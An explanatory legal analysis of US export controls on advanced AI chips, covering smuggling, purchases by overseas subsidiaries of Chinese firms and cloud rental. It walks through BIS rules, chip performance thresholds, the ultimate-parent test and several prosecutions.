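# Investigating access to restricted AI chips through overseas subsidiaries and rented cloud computing

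## The agency, the chips and what counts as an export

Since October 2022, US export controls have limited who may buy the most powerful chips for training and running AI systems. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls and issues export licenses. In a press release on later amendments, BIS said the aim was to restrict China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage".

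Smuggling is the best-known way around the controls, but a Chinese company can also buy the chips through a subsidiary abroad or rent time on chips in a foreign data centre. In both cases, the chips stay where the seller shipped them. Whether anyone broke the law depends on who owns the buyer, who uses the machines and what each company knew. It also depends on the date, because BIS has changed the rules several times. Investigators have to work out most of this from contracts and company records in other countries.

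### The agency

BIS regulates exports of "dual-use" goods, which are civilian products that also have military uses. The State Department controls exports of most weapons. BIS's main powers come from the Export Control Reform Act, which became law in August 2018 as part of the annual defence bill. According to the legal notes to a chip rule in the Federal Register (2026), the Act authorises BIS to keep a list of controlled items, require licences for them, and prohibit their unauthorised movement, including between and within foreign countries. BIS does this through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

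The Act also exempts BIS from the usual duties to propose a rule, take comments and wait before putting it into force. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule on rented computing, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026, three days after BIS filed it for public inspection, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The public had 60 days to comment afterwards. A deal that needed no licence one week may therefore need one the next, so an investigator has to establish when each event happened.

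BIS has a licensing side and an enforcement side. Licensing staff write the regulations, classify products and decide applications together with other departments, mostly relying on what applicants tell them before anything ships. The enforcement side deals with what happens after goods ship, and with shipments for which nobody sought a licence. Its special agents are criminal investigators who can make arrests and carry out searches, and its analysts look for leads in shipping data, licence files and tips. A few export control officers, posted to US embassies and consulates, visit foreign companies to check whether exported goods are where they should be. BIS can impose civil penalties itself, but only the Justice Department can bring criminal cases.

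The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, part 734 of the EAR, lists what the Act lets BIS do outside the United States: investigate, require information from people, check a buyer before granting a licence, and verify a shipment after it arrives. The same passage commits BIS officials to act with "due care" and, as far as possible, consistently with the host country's laws. US law authorises an officer in Kuala Lumpur to ask to see a server, but that authority doesn't oblige a Malaysian company to show it.

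### One server, followed abroad

Suppose a US company sells a server containing eight Nvidia H200 chips to a distributor in Singapore. Sending it out of the United States is an *export*. The distributor then sells the server to a data centre operator in Malaysia, and sending it there is a *reexport*, a shipment from one foreign country to another. A year later the operator hands the server over to a different Malaysian company, possibly without moving it from its rack. This is an *in-country transfer*, which the Bureau of Industry and Security defines as a change in the end use or end user of an item within the same foreign country.

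If the server was only passing through Singapore, it counts as a single export to Malaysia under the regulations. Likewise, a shipment that stops in Singapore on its way to China counts as an export to China, so adding a stopover gives the seller no legal advantage.

The server remains "subject to the EAR" throughout, as US-origin goods do wherever they are. This often misunderstood phrase means only that BIS has jurisdiction over the item. Whether a given movement needs a licence depends on how BIS classifies the item, where it is going, who will get it and what they will do with it.

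If the server stays in Malaysia and a company in Shanghai rents it over the internet, nobody has shipped the server, so it has not been exported or reexported. It is less clear whether taking on the new customer changes the server's "end use" or "end user". Under the remote access rule, an operator needs a licence if its data centre starts to supply a significant volume of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The status of similar arrangements from before November 2026 is disputed, and Morrison Foerster call some of BIS's assertions about them "contestable".

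### Chips made outside the United States

The server in the example left from the United States, but many servers never enter the country. Nvidia designs its chips in California, has them manufactured in Taiwan, and sells many of them in servers that other companies assemble in Asia. BIS claims jurisdiction over these through the foreign direct product rule. Under the version for advanced computing, a foreign-made item is subject to the EAR if it is the "direct product" of certain US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. Testing equipment counts as essential. The item must also be an advanced chip or computer on the US control list. In practice, the rule covers nearly all of these, because advanced chip factories everywhere depend on US design software and US-designed tools. It applies wherever the items are sent, so a Taiwanese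 company that sells a Taiwanese-made server to a Malaysian buyer is making a reexport under US law. BIS kept this worldwide scope when it rewrote the chip rules in November 2026. It can also notify a particular company that a foreign-made item is subject to the EAR and needs a licence.

### Which chips, and how to measure them

BIS gives each controlled product a classification number. Advanced chips fall mainly under 3A090 and computers containing them under 4A090, while some related numbers ending in ".z" pick up products that belong to another category but have a covered chip inside. The text of 3A090 in the Federal Register (2025) sorts chips by a measure called total processing performance, or TPP. A chip falls into the top tier, 3A090.a, if it meets either of two tests:

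- its TPP is 4,800 or more; or
- its TPP is 1,600 or more and its "performance density" (roughly, TPP per square millimetre of chip) is 5.92 or more.

The second test covers chips that are smaller but just as advanced. A lower tier, 3A090.b, covers somewhat weaker chips, and 3A090.c covers high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to run at full speed. Both processor tiers exclude chips with a TPP under 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centres, so they don't cover most gaming hardware.

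The formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed, in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), and neural networks consist largely of these operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying speed by bit length makes the figures comparable across formats. If a chip has several processing units, their TPPs are added together, and if different bit lengths give different totals, the highest one counts.

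Two mistakes are easy to make when taking numbers from a specification sheet. Manufacturers count each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so the sheet's figure usually includes the 2 in the formula, and doubling it again gives twice the right answer. Manufacturers also often quote speeds with "sparsity", a technique that skips some of the zeros in a calculation, but the Federal Register text requires the figure without it.

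Take the H200. Nvidia's specification sheet gives 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, with a footnote saying that this is with sparsity. Sparsity doubles the figure, so the usable one is 1,979:

TPP = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

At 16 bits the chip runs at half the speed on numbers twice as long, so the result is the same. The H200's TPP is therefore more than three times the 4,800 threshold. This is also consistent with the January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, which names the H200 as an example of a chip with a TPP below 21,000. Someone who missed the footnote would get 31,664 and wrongly place the chip above 21,000, where a different licensing policy applies.

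For an item with more than one chip, the licence application rules require applicants to add up the TPP of every chip, according to CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces US trade regulations. The eight-chip server has a total TPP of 126,656. The remote access rule applies the same measure to whole data centres, with a threshold of 12 million.

### Which countries and which companies

Country Group D:5 is the BIS list of countries under a US arms embargo. China is on it, and for export control purposes China includes Hong Kong. Macau has no place on the list, but the chip rules treat it in the same way. Since 19 November 2026 an exporter of top-tier chips has generally needed a licence in any of these cases:

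- The chips are going to a country in Group D:5, or in D:1 or D:4, two other groups that BIS uses for national security and missile concerns.
- They are going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the seller reports the transaction.
- The buyer has its headquarters in Group D:5 or Macau, or has an ultimate parent there, wherever the buyer itself may be.
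- The exporter knows that the chips are for a data centre that will supply significant computing power to companies of that kind.

If the server went from the United States to Singapore and on to Malaysia on 18 November 2026, nobody needed a licence in practice, provided no company in the chain had a Chinese parent or a large Chinese customer. A worldwide licence requirement from the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was still formally in place, but BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it, and it never did. If the same shipment was made two days later, both legs needed a licence unless the American exemption applied.

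### What a company has to know

The last item on that list depends on what the exporter knows, and the EAR define knowledge more broadly than everyday English does. Knowledge includes being certain, or nearly certain, of a fact, and also "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". The Bureau of Industry and Security can infer that awareness from evidence that a person consciously disregarded known facts or wilfully avoided learning them.

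This wording has been in the EAR since 1996. Compliance Enforcement, a New York University blog, traces the "high probability" standard to the US law against bribing foreign officials, which has included it since 1988. The standard is important there when a company pays an agent, the agent pays the bribe, and the company says it didn't know. Chip sales through intermediaries are structured in much the same way.

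The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also publishes guidance on "red flags", which it describes as abnormal circumstances suggesting that an export may be headed for an inappropriate use, user or destination. BIS states that the guidance does not change or interpret the EAR. A missed red flag is therefore evidence about what a company knew, but it does not by itself prove that the company was aware of a high probability of such a use, user or destination.

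Knowledge hardly matters in a simple sale to a buyer in Beijing, because sending the chips to China without a licence is normally enough for a civil penalty. Cases are harder when the seller, the owner and the user are three different companies, because each may see only the contract it signed. The control on data centres depends on what the exporter knew at the time of the transaction. Suppose a server maker ships to a Malaysian operator in March, and the operator signs up a large Chinese customer in June. If the server maker had no inkling of the Chinese customer in March, it has probably done nothing wrong, and the duty to get a licence falls on the operator from June. But if the server maker's staff were emailing about the Chinese customer in February, it had knowledge, even though the sales contract named only the operator.

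### The three routes

Restricted computing power can reach a Chinese company in three main ways. The first is physical diversion, where someone buys chips for an acceptable destination and then moves them to China without the required licence. This usually involves false papers, and the chips are missing from where they are supposed to be.

The second is purchase by a subsidiary. The buyer might be a Malaysian company whose ultimate parent is Chinese, and the chips stay in Malaysia. Since January 2026 BIS has been willing to consider applications to export the H200 from the United States to China case by case, under a long list of conditions. But the same rule in the Federal Register kept a presumption that BIS will refuse applications for the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Under the rule as written, a Chinese company may therefore have a better chance of getting a licence for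 its Shanghai office than for its data centre in Malaysia.

The third route is rental, in which the Chinese company pays to use chips held by a company it doesn't own. The Bureau of Industry and Security calls its new control on rental "a logical extension of existing controls", reasoning that a company that needs a licence to buy the chips shouldn't be able to get the same computing power remotely without one. The routes can overlap, for example when a Chinese company's subsidiary buys the chips and rents them to its parent.

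## Sorting the conduct: smuggling, subsidiary purchase or cloud rental

In the summer of 2026 a White House official accused Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, of illegally obtaining Nvidia's best chips and using them remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips*, reported the accusation and noted that renting chips in another country was legal at the time. If a Thai company had bought the chips honestly and rented them out, it is hard to say which rule anyone had broken. If somebody had lied to get the chips to Thailand, or had sent some of them on to China, there was an offence to investigate. An investigator has to work out which of these things happened before deciding whether anyone broke the law.

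### Four questions

Four questions sort most cases:

1. Where are the chips now?
2. Who ultimately owns the company that bought them?
3. Who uses the computing power?
4. What did each party tell the others, and what did they tell the US government?

If an eight-chip server that a Malaysian data centre operator bought through a Singapore distributor turns up in Shenzhen, and nobody had a licence to send it there, somebody has smuggled it. The operator's owners and customers may help explain why, but they don't change the offence. If the server is in the operator's rack with the right serial number, nobody has smuggled it yet. A missing server is a lead but not proof of smuggling, because the operator may have sold it to another Malaysian company or returned it for repair rather than sent it to China.

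Ownership matters most when the server is where it should be. If the operator's ultimate parent is in Beijing, the seller may have needed a licence even though the server was never in China. The investigator needs to know who owned the operator on the day of the sale, because the owner may have changed since.

A Malaysian-owned data centre can also have every server in place but rent them all to a single customer in Shanghai. An inspector who counts the servers and a researcher who looks up the shareholders will both find nothing wrong. Identifying the customer requires access to contracts, bills or network records.

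Statements between buyer and seller help show who is responsible, though they usually don't identify the route. In March 2026 the Department of Justice announced a case against three people over servers supposedly meant for Thailand. Prosecutors say that during the dealings the seller said US companies are "restricted from selling to businesses or end users headquartered in China". The first order fell through after the chip maker tried and failed to verify the Thai end user. Two months later one of the defendants tried to order another 500 servers for a second Thai company, and signed a certificate naming that company as the end user. A buyer who has heard such a warning can't easily claim ignorance of the rule. The certificate, if false, would support a claim by the seller that the buyer deceived it.

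All four answers need dates, because the licence rules have changed several times.

### What prosecutors must prove for smuggling

"Smuggling" is a loose word for several separate crimes. BIS special agent Tyler Fox set out the main ones in an affidavit against Benlin Yuan, the president of a Virginia IT company (*Criminal Complaint*, 2025).

The broadest charge is a violation of the Export Control Reform Act. To convict someone of exporting chips without a licence, prosecutors must prove that:

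- the chips needed a licence for the place they were going to;
- nobody had that licence;
- the defendant exported the chips, tried to, conspired to, or caused someone else to; and
- the defendant acted wilfully.

Documents usually settle the first two points. Fox could list the classification number of each product in the case, and BIS can search its own licence records. Wilfulness is harder to prove. Under BIS's *Part 764*, which covers violations of the EAR, wilfulness distinguishes a crime from a civil matter. Courts have generally taken it to mean that the defendant knew the conduct was illegal, though not necessarily which regulation it broke. Prosecutors therefore devote much of their charging papers to fake labels and private messages, since people who believe a shipment is legal have little reason to disguise it.

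A separate smuggling statute, 18 USC 554, prohibits knowingly sending goods out of the United States in breach of any US law. It also covers people who buy, hide, sell or help to move goods before they leave, if they know the goods are meant for illegal export. Prosecutors can therefore use it against a warehouse owner who never exports anything. But the statute applies only if the goods leave the United States or someone intends them to. A server built in Taiwan and sold in Malaysia never enters the United States, so prosecutors have to rely on the Export Control Reform Act instead.

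The third crime is knowingly filing a false export declaration, under 13 USC 305. Exporters must file a declaration electronically for goods worth $2,500 or more, and for goods of any value that need a licence. Prosecutors who can show that an exporter deliberately described AI chips as "adapters" may have a case even if they can't trace the chips to their final buyer.

### Three prosecutions

The largest of the 2025 cases came from a Texas investigation called Operation Gatekeeper. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. They received more than $50 million in wire transfers from China and falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who would get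 them. Both pleaded guilty in October 2025.

Fox's affidavit describes a connected part of the network. In May 2025 agents heard about pallets of Nvidia chips in a New Jersey warehouse. Two days later they watched workers replace the Nvidia labels with labels for "SANDKYAN", which Fox believed to be a fake company. BIS detained the chips. The intended recipient thought an undercover agent had stolen them, and one of the alleged conspirators offered $1 million for their release, subject to an inspection. Yuan allegedly helped find the inspectors, agreed that they shouldn't mention China, and then directed discussions about a false story to tell BIS.

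Yuan's company was a subsidiary of an IT firm in Beijing, but the case was smuggling because the chips were on their way to China. An investigator who began with ownership might have classified it as a subsidiary purchase.

In November 2025, prosecutors in Florida charged four people with sending chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) alleges that the buyer was Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that never took part in a property deal. The company allegedly helped to export 400 A100 chips between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two further shipments, one of ten Hewlett Packard supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s. The defendants allegedly received over $3.89 million from China, and some also face money laundering charges.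 Prosecutors say the defendants knew they needed licences and never applied for any.

The third case is much bigger. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer, along with Ruei-Tsang Chang from its Taiwan office and a broker, Ting-Wei Sun. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, they got a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. Many of the servers went from the United States through Taiwan to the company, which had them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China. Prosecutors don't say how much of the $2.5 billion worth went to China in total, but the defendants allegedly diverted at least $510 million worth during a few weeks in April and May 2025.

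The defendants allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of dummy servers to satisfy the manufacturer's auditors. Before a Commerce Department inspection, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing some of the dummies by using a hair dryer to move labels and serial number stickers. An inspector therefore needs to see that a server works, not just that it is in a rack with the right sticker.

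Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). In December prosecutors added a Chinese businessman, Shuwei Shao, to the case. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and awaits trial, while Chang and Shao are fugitives, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026). Prosecutors haven't charged Super Micro, which blames "three rogue individuals" for getting around its compliance process.

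These cases belong to a larger group: in a joint statement of 16 November 2026, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) counted seventeen defendants charged in six investigations under the Trump administration, over the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors. The figure covers people charged, not people convicted, and the departments describe all six investigations as smuggling cases. The total is therefore weak evidence of how well prosecutors would do against a company that bought or rented chips without moving them.

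### Offences that can apply when the chips stay put

Many of the violations listed in Part 764 don't require anyone to move a chip. The simplest is doing something that requires a licence without having one. If a server maker sells without a licence to a Malaysian company with a Chinese ultimate parent, at a time when the rules require one, it has committed a violation even if the server never leaves Malaysia. Other offences can apply to other people involved in the sale.

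Section 764.2(b) applies to anyone who causes, induces, helps with or approves a prohibited act. This could cover a Chinese parent company that told its Malaysian subsidiary to order the chips, or a broker who arranged the deal. The charge fails if the sale needed no licence and nobody broke another rule, because there was then no prohibited act to cause or aid.

*Acting with knowledge of a violation.* Section 764.2(e) prohibits a long list of dealings with an item subject to the EAR, including buying, storing, using, financing and servicing it, if the person knows, in the EAR's broad sense of the word, that a violation connected with the item has occurred, is about to occur, or is intended. Suppose a Thai company got its chips with false papers and then rented them to a customer in Shanghai, at a time when renting needed no licence. On its face, the section covers the Thai company's bank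 if the bank knew about the papers. It may also cover the customer if the customer knew, depending on whether running a program on someone else's server counts as "using" the server. The way the chips were obtained would therefore matter even if the rental itself was lawful.

*Misrepresentation.* Section 764.2(g) prohibits false or misleading statements to US officials, made directly or through another person, in an investigation, in export documents, or in connection with a transaction subject to the EAR. Its text doesn't require the transaction to have needed a licence. A false end-user certificate given to a server maker can violate the section if the server maker passes the information on to officials, for example in an export filing. The section prohibits any false or misleading statement, but it prohibits concealment only if the hidden fact is "material". A company is therefore more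 exposed if it falsely denies having Chinese shareholders than if it just doesn't mention them.

The same section also treats statements as continuing in effect, so a company must tell BIS in writing as soon as it learns of a material change. A Malaysian operator that accurately certified in March that it had no Chinese customers could violate the rule if it signed one in June and didn't report it.

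Prosecutors can also bring a charge outside the EAR, conspiracy to defraud the United States, as they did in the Super Micro case. It covers using deceit to obstruct a federal agency's work, and prosecutors don't have to show that the plan also broke another law. The charge could fit a structural case in which the parties lied to BIS about who was behind a data centre.

### Can it be evasion if no licence was required?

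The most disputed offence is evasion. Section 764.2(h) prohibits any transaction or other action taken "with intent to evade the provisions" of the Act or the EAR. Suppose renting chips needs no licence, and a Chinese company rents them in Malaysia because it can't get a licence to import them. The company plainly intends to get around the controls, but the question is whether that intent is enough to violate the section.

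There is a decent case that conduct can count as evasion even without an unlicensed export. The offences of causing, attempting and conspiring all refer to a violation or a prohibited act, while the evasion offence refers only to intent. If evasion also required an unlicensed export, the offence would add little, because exporting without a licence is already a violation. That narrow reading would also mean that companies with good legal advice could defeat the purpose of the controls. Supporters of the broader reading can also point to concealment, since a company that hides its owner behind a nominee presumably expects trouble if the owner is revealed.

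The case against starts from the same words, since it is hard to "evade" a provision that doesn't apply to you. Tax lawyers have long distinguished between arranging your affairs to owe less tax, which is legal, and hiding taxable income, which isn't. A company that reads the chip rules and stays outside them is doing the equivalent of the first. If BIS could punish it anyway, nobody could rely on the text of the rules. Courts are also reluctant to impose penalties, especially criminal ones, without fair warning.

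Concealment is also weaker evidence than it looks, because companies keep their owners and customers private for commercial reasons. A Chinese buyer may hide its identity because it fears that a cautious supplier will refuse a legal sale.

The government's own actions also suggest that the evasion offence doesn't cover rental. Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, reported in August 2026 that BIS enforcement staff were drawing up one list of countries with black markets moving chips into China and another of countries where Chinese firms used chips remotely. No general offence covered the remote use that the second list tracked. The House of Representatives had passed a bill to give BIS authority over remote access, and in November BIS wrote the remote access rule. These steps would have been less necessary if the evasion offence already covered rental. BIS could reply that agencies often write rules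 to clarify existing law. It did call the new rule a "logical extension" of what came before, but an extension normally covers something that the old rule didn't.

BIS has used the evasion charge against a subsidiary of a foreign company. In 2021 it settled a case with VTA Telecom, a California subsidiary of a state-owned Vietnamese telecoms company, in which the first charge was evasion, according to Torres Trade Law's *EAR Enforcement Actions in 2021 BIS Enforcement Digest*. The settlement also covered charges of misrepresentation and prohibited conduct, so we can't tell from it whether BIS would bring an evasion charge alone. Because the case was settled, we also can't tell whether the charge would survive in court.

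The case against seems stronger when a company hides nothing. But the argument matters in fewer cases than one might expect, because concealment often changes the answer to whether a licence was required. Imagine that a Chinese cloud company sells its Malaysian subsidiary to a businessman in Singapore, and two weeks later the subsidiary orders chips:

- Under a secret side letter, the businessman must follow the Chinese company's instructions and give the shares back for a dollar. The sale is a sham, and the Chinese company arguably never stopped being the ultimate parent. If so, the order needed a licence all along, and BIS can charge an ordinary violation without any theory of evasion.
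- The businessman paid the full price and can run the company as he likes. The Chinese company has really given up its subsidiary. Even if it openly says that it sold because of US export controls, this looks like lawful avoidance.
- The businessman paid the full price, but with a loan from the Chinese company, which is also the subsidiary's only customer. Here the lawyers will earn their fees. BIS would need to find out who makes the decisions, and whether anyone lied about it.

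The legal puzzle fully arises only when the structure is real, nobody lied, and the motive was to avoid the controls. An investigator who can show only the motive has a weak case. An email suggesting that the company build in Malaysia because it would need a licence in China proves very little, since a company trying to obey the law would write the same thing. An email telling staff to hide the company's ownership from the seller is much more useful.

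### Companies that do both

According to Gulf News' *Nvidia chip diversion* (2026), prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, presents itself as an ordinary cloud provider while helping to divert Nvidia chips to China. They haven't charged Megaspeed, which says its business is lawful.

A real data centre is good cover for smuggling because it gives a seller a believable reason for large orders and gives inspectors working machines to look at. If a Malaysian operator buys 100 servers, installs 80 and sends 20 to China, an inspector who visits the main hall and checks a sample may find nothing wrong. To find the missing 20, someone has to check all 100 serial numbers in the purchase records against the servers on site.

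The investigator should then classify the servers separately rather than put the whole company in one category. The 20 missing servers are a smuggling case. The other 80 raise the usual questions about who owns and uses them, and the operator may have bought and used them legally. It also matters when the operator decided to ship the 20. If it planned to from the start, it lied when it told the seller that it would use all 100 itself, and the seller would not have known the true end user of the order. If it decided later, the original statement was true, but the operator may have broken the duty to correct it, as well as the rule against shipping without a licence.

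Smuggled chips can also be rented out. If the Thai party in the Moonshot accusation had obtained its chips through fraud, they would still have been tied to a violation even if the rental contract was ordinary. An investigator looking at a rental should therefore also ask how the operator got its hardware.

The table sets out where each kind of case usually turns.

| Route | Decisive fact | Best evidence | Likely offence |
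|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggling | Someone moved the chips to a place that needed a licence, and nobody had one | Serial numbers, shipping records, seized goods, messages about the real destination | Unlicensed export or reexport; conspiracy; smuggling under 18 USC 554 if the goods left the United States; false export filings |
| Purchase by a subsidiary | The buyer had a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent on the date of sale, and the rules then required a licence | Share registers, side agreements, loan and payment records, end-user certificates | Unlicensed export, reexport or transfer; causing or aiding it; misrepresentation if someone lied about the owner |
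| Cloud rental | A data centre supplied significant computing power to companies with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent, on or after 19 November 2026 | Customer contracts, bills, usage records, sales emails | Supply without a licence; misrepresentation if someone lied about the customer. Before that date, often none, unless someone lied or the chips had a violation in their past |
| Mixed | Some servers left and others stayed | A full serial number check against purchase records, plus evidence of when the operator decided to ship | Smuggling charges for the servers that left; the owner and user decide the rest |

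## Tracing the buyer to its ultimate parent

A company with a Kuala Lumpur address and an all-Malaysian staff can still count as Chinese under the chip rules if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. BIS has made this test hard to apply to past sales. Between 2023 and 2026 it wrote the test, moved it to another part of the EAR, seemed to stop enforcing it, and then announced that the test had applied all along.

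### The headquarters and ultimate parent test

From 17 November 2023, a seller needed a licence to send covered chips to any company "headquartered in, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in" Macau or Country Group D:5, as quoted in Baker McKenzie's *BIS clarifies that license requirements for advanced computing items*.

A company counts as Chinese if it meets either half of the test. A Malaysian operator with only Malaysian shareholders could still be Chinese if its managers run it from an office in Shenzhen. The place of registration doesn't determine where a company is headquartered. Alibaba's holding company is registered in the Cayman Islands, but its headquarters are elsewhere.

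To apply the second half, an investigator traces control upward from the buyer until reaching a company that no other company controls. The wording refers to a parent *company*, so a person doesn't seem to count. If a Chinese citizen living in Singapore personally owns the Malaysian operator and runs it from Singapore, neither half applies on a plain reading, but the second half would apply if she owned it through a company in Shanghai.

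The hard part is deciding what counts as a "parent". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) uses the term without defining it or giving a percentage. Lawyers and accountants normally call one company another's parent if it controls the other, usually through more than half of the votes or the power to appoint most of the board. That test is a reasonable starting point, but an investigator who finds only a 45% shareholder and a friendly board should expect a dispute over whether that shareholder is a parent.

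It is also unclear whether a buyer can have more than one ultimate parent, which matters for joint ventures. Baker McKenzie notes that this question came up in 2023 and that the 2026 guidance doesn't address it. The guidance refers at one point to "ultimate parent companies" in the plural, which in the firm's view "arguably prolongs the debate".

### How the test moved

BIS first wrote the test into section 744.23 of the EAR as an end-user control, a rule about who gets the goods. It applied only if the seller had "knowledge" that the chips were going to such a company (Hogan Lovells, *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*).

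In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule introduced a worldwide licence requirement. According to Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits*, the rule also sorted countries into tiers and added controls on the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of some closed AI models. Because the licence requirement was worldwide, it covered Chinese subsidiaries too. BIS moved the headquarters test for top-tier chips into this requirement in section 742.6, but left the test for the weaker 3A090.b chips in section 744.23.

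When BIS stopped enforcing the rule in May 2025, it said in a press release that it would also rescind and replace the rule. A press release can't repeal a regulation, and BIS had still not issued a replacement by June 2026, according to *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026). For top-tier chips, the licence requirement for Chinese subsidiaries now existed only in a rule that BIS had promised not to enforce.

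Sellers asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) whether they still needed licences for these subsidiaries, and on 31 May 2026 it said they did. According to the guidance, the non-enforcement policy covered the new worldwide requirement but not the older one for companies with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent. In June, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) added that the same applied to servers and other products containing the chips.

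### Was there a gap?

BIS maintains that there was never a gap. According to Tolomia (2026), a spokesperson told reporters that the guidance clarified requirements "that have been in place since 2023".

Senator Elizabeth Warren disagreed. In a July letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), she wrote that the guidance had closed a loophole that the attempted rescission had created. Some Trump administration officials seem to have shared her worry. *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported their concern that Chinese firms had used overseas subsidiaries to get Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200. The law firms used milder words. Crowell & Moring wrote of "an ambiguity", and Greenberg Traurig of "industry-wide confusion" that could have led to accidental violations.

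BIS has the better argument on the text. The regulation never stopped requiring a licence, and BIS changed only what it planned to enforce. Even that change was legally doubtful, because the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, decided on 12 May 2026 that the non-enforcement policy was a "rule" and couldn't formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress. The opposing reading also leads to the odd result that a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia would have needed a licence for the weaker chips but not for an H200, because the control on the weaker chips had never left section 744.23.

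BIS's case is weaker on fairness. Rosenbaum and Levitt describe the press release as a statement that BIS would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, while the guidance describes the release as covering only the rule's "new compliance requirements". A careful lawyer might have noticed the difference in 2025, but a sales manager probably wouldn't have, and BIS took a year to explain it.

A seller that shipped H200s to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary in October 2025 without a licence probably broke the rules, and BIS could seek a civil penalty. A criminal case would be much harder to bring because it requires wilfulness. A seller who read the press release and honestly thought the requirement had lapsed would have a good defence, but that defence would be much weaker if the seller had told the subsidiary to leave its parent off the paperwork.

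Letters from BIS could decide such a case. If BIS told a seller that it didn't need a licence, a penalty for that sale would be hard to defend. Warren asked for every written communication after May 2025 in which BIS told a company whether it needed a licence to ship to these subsidiaries.

Law firms also disagree about what the seller had to know. Baker McKenzie read the May 2025 announcement as effectively a return to the 2023 control, which depended on knowledge. Hogan Lovells point out that the guidance instead relies on section 742.6, which imposes strict liability, so a seller is liable even if it didn't know the buyer was Chinese. The difference matters most to a seller that checked the buyer properly but was deceived about a hidden owner, because it violated the EAR under section 742.6 but not under the 2023 wording. The guidance supports Hogan Lovells' reading, at least for sales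 after May 2026. For earlier sales, a seller could argue that BIS hadn't yet explained which section it was enforcing.

The guidance also gave some relief to data centres that already had the chips. "Bona fide operators" who otherwise comply with the EAR may go on using, storing, servicing and disposing of them "until further notice". Without this, an operator who learned from the guidance that its servers came from an unlicensed sale might have had to switch them off, because the EAR prohibit knowingly using items connected with a violation. BIS didn't define "bona fide", so it is unclear whether a Chinese-owned operator that bought the chips itself would qualify. The relief doesn't excuse the companies that sold the chips. BIS also pointed readers to its procedure for voluntary self-disclosure, which Greenberg Traurig took as a possible sign that it would look into past sales.

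According to Warren's letter, the Chinese technology company Huawei used a shell company to order potentially millions of advanced chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. BIS responded in January 2025 with the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, which makes factories presume that an advanced chip needs a licence unless they carry out certain checks. Warren argued that the presumption had force only while BIS enforced the worldwide licence requirement, and that the May 2026 guidance did not address this. In June, Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026) reported that two senators, one from each party, had asked for tighter rules on factories that might make chips for Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries.

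The headquarters test already requires a factory to get a licence if it knowingly supplies a Chinese front company. The presumption adds an incentive to investigate who owns the customer. Without it, a factory that finds no Chinese owner can treat the customer as acceptable, even if it didn't search very hard.

### The Affiliates Rule

BIS also has an ownership rule that does set a percentage, and the two are easy to confuse. It concerns the Entity List, a BIS list of foreign companies and other parties to whom nobody may send controlled items without a licence, which BIS usually refuses. BIS traditionally treated a listed company's subsidiaries as "legally distinct", so the restrictions generally applied only to the company on the list. A listed company could therefore set up a new subsidiary that sellers could often deal with.

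The Affiliates Rule, which BIS issued on 29 September 2025, extended the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed parties, "directly or indirectly, individually or in the aggregate" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). According to Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025), owners on the separate Military End User List also counted, as did some parties under US financial sanctions, but the rule covered only companies outside the United States. Owners had to be listed by name. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* explains that, under BIS's answers to common questions, a military hospital belonging to an unlisted army unit wasn't automatically covered.

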